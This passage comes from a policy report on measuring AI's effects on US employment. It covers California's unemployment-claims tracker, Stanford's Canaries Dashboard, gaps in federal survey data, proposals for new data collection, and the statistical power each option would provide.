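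The paper's historical evidence is stronger for the losses than for the later gains. In US industries more exposed to automation patents, employment at firms that existed before 1977 had fallen behind by 1982, by about 5% of the industry's initial employment per standard deviation of exposure (standard error 1.8 points). By 1998 newer firms seemed to have made up about 6 points, but the standard error was 7.2. The recovery in the model also depends on how much people cut their working hours as they get richer. If they cut them more, paid hours are still about half a percent below their starting path after 15 years.

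Esposito and Zhang also looked for an AI effect in job flows at US workplaces across 72 industries, up to early 2026. Existing workplaces in industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost 1.1 percentage points more of their 2019 employment, with a standard error of 1.9. This is a null result, and the minimum detectable effect was about 5 points. Esposito and Zhang accept that the result is consistent with either a slow spread of AI or no effect at all.

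### California's claims tracker

In June 2026 California became the first US state to publish unemployment claims by AI exposure. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the California AI-Unemployment Tracker works. Claimants pick their last occupation from a list. The tracker gives each occupation two scores, Eloundou and colleagues' rating of what AI could do and a measure of actual Claude use, and sorts claims into high, moderate and low exposure. It breaks the results down by education, industry, region and other characteristics.

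According to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*, the figures come out monthly, about two to three weeks after each month ends, and are revised as late claims arrive.

Up to May 2026 the tracker showed no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations. Hyman and colleagues call these occupations' share of claims broadly stable, at 27.8% in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, and report that it has not risen significantly since before the pandemic. If they tested this 2.5-point difference, its standard error must be at least 1.3 points and the minimum detectable effect at least 3.6 points. Claims from exposed workers would then have to rise by almost a fifth, with other claims unchanged, before the test would reliably detect the increase.

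Unemployment claims rose clearly in some groups. Claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed jobs went from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by more than half. But the average exposure of Bay Area claimants started rising several months before ChatGPT's release, a problem that also weakens other evidence. Comparing July with November also includes seasonal changes. The claims peaked in 2023, long before the payroll gap for young workers reached its current size, so either AI did not cause most of these layoffs or layoffs can come before a fall in hiring.

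To check that the tracker can detect AI layoffs, Hyman and colleagues looked at six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims from these employers' workers ran at about 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs. About 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks. This shows that laid-off office workers do file claims, but not that the statewide figures would reveal such layoffs, because the researchers already knew which employers and weeks to look at. At a 58% filing rate, it would take about 2,200 extra layoffs a month to raise claims from the exposed graduates by 10%.

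The tracker is weakest for young workers, the group for which the payroll evidence is strongest. Its charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are too small and noisy, and many young people have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits.

### Stanford's Canaries Dashboard

Stanford's project has three parts: the Canaries Dashboard, a tracker of economy-wide change and a collection of surveys on AI adoption. The dashboard updates the payroll study of young workers every month with ADP data. The mid-2026 edition follows 25,000 firms that were ADP clients throughout the five years to April 2026. They employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. Since then, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. Employment of workers of all ages has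 grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

The comparison group is small because the least exposed fifth of occupations holds only 6.4% of the sample's jobs, and young workers hold 7.4% of all jobs. If young workers were spread evenly across occupations, the group would include about 22,000 of them.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard follows only firms present in its data for all five years, which prevents a change of payroll company from looking like a hiring boom or a mass layoff. But this also excludes every firm that opened or closed in that time. If new firms create much of the new work, as Esposito and Zhang argue, the dashboard will miss those jobs however long it runs. The lab presents the dashboard as a source of early signals and says the sample does not represent the whole labor market.

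| | California tracker | Canaries Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Main figures | New unemployment claims by exposure | Employment by age and exposure |
| Updates | Monthly | Monthly |
| Best at detecting | Layoffs of established workers | Falling employment of young workers |
| Level that counts as an alarm | None stated | None stated |
| False-alarm rate | None stated | None stated |
| Planned response | Help for affected workers, with no trigger | None stated |

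*California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) calls the state's tracker an "early warning system". The state plans to use it to decide where people need job-search support, retraining or advice on health coverage. Without a stated threshold, officials could see the same rise in claims and either act or wait.

Stanford's Transformation Tracker uses set rules to grade 12 national indicators of whether AI is producing explosive growth in which machines replace labor. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. One of the strong ones is the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which was already rising long before generative AI. It counts as strong evidence under the rules because the rise has continued, so an indicator can be graded strong even when AI has changed nothing.

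### The condition of official data

Private and state dashboards matter more because the main national survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS), is getting weaker. In September 2025 more than forty economists and policy experts, including Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025). They warned that CPS response rates had fallen significantly over a decade and that the government last enlarged the survey's sample in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000 households. If a fifth of respondents drop out, the random error of a simple average grows by about 12%. Bias is the larger danger if people who have lost a job are harder to reach than people who have kept one.

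A government shutdown stopped the survey in October 2025. The missing month has little effect on a three-year average but a larger effect on monitoring. Any three-month average that includes it rests on two months of data, which raises its standard error by about 22% if the months are independent. Researchers who follow individuals from one year to the next also cannot match October 2025 responses to those from October 2024 or October 2026.

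The biggest gap is that no federal source connects AI use to employment. The quarterly survey of AI hours covers only about 5,000 adults. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and also keeps records of those firms' workers, but Beech notes that it does not link the two. Exposure scores are a poor substitute, partly because many are built from the Labor Department's database of occupational tasks. According to Beech, that database averages only 71 observations per occupation, and some of its data date from 2006.

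### Proposals and where they stand

Goldschlag makes eleven proposals. The two most important for detecting job loss are adding occupations to the Census Bureau's wage records and linking firms' answers about AI to those records. Occupations could come from tax returns, on which people write their job, or from the states, where Washington already requires employers to report them. Goldschlag would also add the national directory of new hires, to which employers must report within 20 days.

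The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) suggests monthly CPS questions on whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. It also suggests a yearly supplement on time spent and time saved, and recommends that states collect occupation and hours in their wage records. The economists' letter calls for a larger CPS sample and an AI supplement.

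The proposals differ in part on whether to add questions to the government's monthly survey of job openings. Nine senators suggested adding questions on AI and on occupations. Goldschlag supports the AI questions but thinks occupation data should be collected through wage records. The Foundation for American Innovation would leave the survey unchanged, since only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month and a longer form could lead some of them to stop responding.

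Most of this is still only planned. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effects on jobs. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, written before any launch of the hub, proposes that it collect new data and publish frequent analyses. In August 2026 Beech still described the hub as a plan. Two bipartisan bills that would require new data, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, were also still proposals. In the 2026 budget, Congress had directed the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track jobs that AI creates and destroys. In late July, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that two senators, one from each party, were pushing for more and better data.

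California has moved faster. According to CAPPS's *New Developments for California Employers*, the governor's executive order required a public dashboard by August 19, 2026, and the dashboard appeared almost two months early. The order also asks for recommendations on what employers should disclose in layoff notices. At the national level, a task force convened by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker Nvidia published 19 recommendations in December 2026, including some on labor data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). The task force wants organizations to design or carry out the recommendations within 12 to 24 months, so some of the data might not exist before late 2028.

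### Which proposals would sharpen the estimates most

Some proposals would reduce the minimum detectable effect much more than others. The first four rows below use the invented survey from the discussion of power, with 250 occupation groups, ten young workers in each, and a correlation of 0.02 between workers in the same group.

| Change | Comparison | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Double the household sample | Exposed and other occupations, all ages | 5% smaller |
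| Double the household sample | The same, young workers only | 24% smaller |
| Put occupations in wage records | Exposed and other occupations, all ages | 10% smaller |
| Put occupations in wage records | The same, young workers only | 59% smaller |
| Link firms' AI use to wage records | Firms that use AI and firms that don't | About 70% smaller than with 7,000 workplaces |

Wage records would help most with young workers, for whom small samples are the main problem. Tax returns have an advantage over new state rules because earlier returns already list people's occupations and could supply years of data from before ChatGPT. A state that starts collecting occupations in 2027 would have no such baseline.

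The last row assumes that employment varies as much at US firms as at Danish workplaces. The Census Bureau's survey of firms reaches about 1.2 million businesses, and 10% to 15% respond. With 120,000 responses and 24% of firms using AI, the minimum detectable effect would be about 1%. That is roughly the employment loss the Danish workplace comparison would have found if all the time saved had turned into job cuts. Linking the surveys would therefore improve precision the most. It would not solve the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much they use it.

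Measuring AI hours by occupation would let researchers convert the minimum detectable effect in jobs into hours of work lost per hour of AI use, though it would not reduce that minimum. The Budget Lab comparison can reliably detect a relative job loss of about 9%. If AI time follows the exposure scores, that equals about 0.7 hours of lost work per hour of AI use. If AI time is as evenly spread as the survey of work hours suggests, it equals about 3 hours, and the comparison can detect almost no plausible effect. The proposed CPS questions on time spent using AI would do much to show which is true. Almost nobody used generative AI at work before late 2022, so even questions added late would measure most of the change since then.

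### Triggers based on AI use or capability

A government could also decide in advance to measure jobs more closely once AI use or abilities reach a set level, without waiting for jobs to change. For example, it could enlarge the CPS sample in exposed occupations when AI hours are high enough that full conversion would cut jobs in those occupations by 5% relative to others.

The main argument for using hours of AI use as a trigger for closer measurement is that use rises before employment falls. Closer measurement also costs little compared with restricting AI or paying benefits, so a false alarm would do little harm. Hours of use may miss much of the work that agents do, so a government might prefer a trigger based on capability, such as AI being able to complete every task in some occupation.

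The trigger level is hard to choose because it depends on how AI time is distributed across occupations. If AI time follows exposure scores, the 5% trigger in the example corresponds to AI hours of about 6.5% across the economy, and AI hours had already reached 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If AI time is spread more evenly, the trigger corresponds to about 28%, which is more than fifteen years away at recent growth. Setting the level sensibly therefore requires the occupation-level data that the trigger is supposed to prompt the government to collect.

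Use is also a poor guide to job loss. AI hours grew by half from late 2024 to mid-2026 without a clear fall in overall employment in exposed occupations. Capability triggers would tend to go off even earlier, since a language model could speed up most computing tasks long before people used one for them. Companies that publish usage logs can also change their methods or stop publishing. Goldschlag's proposals for a standard method and for data-sharing agreements with statistical agencies would reduce that risk.

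Even with better trigger levels, data collected only after a trigger fires would have no baseline, so researchers could not tell a new decline from an old trend. This is a reason to start the permanent records now, regardless of how AI use changes, and to keep triggers for temporary additions such as larger samples or more frequent releases.
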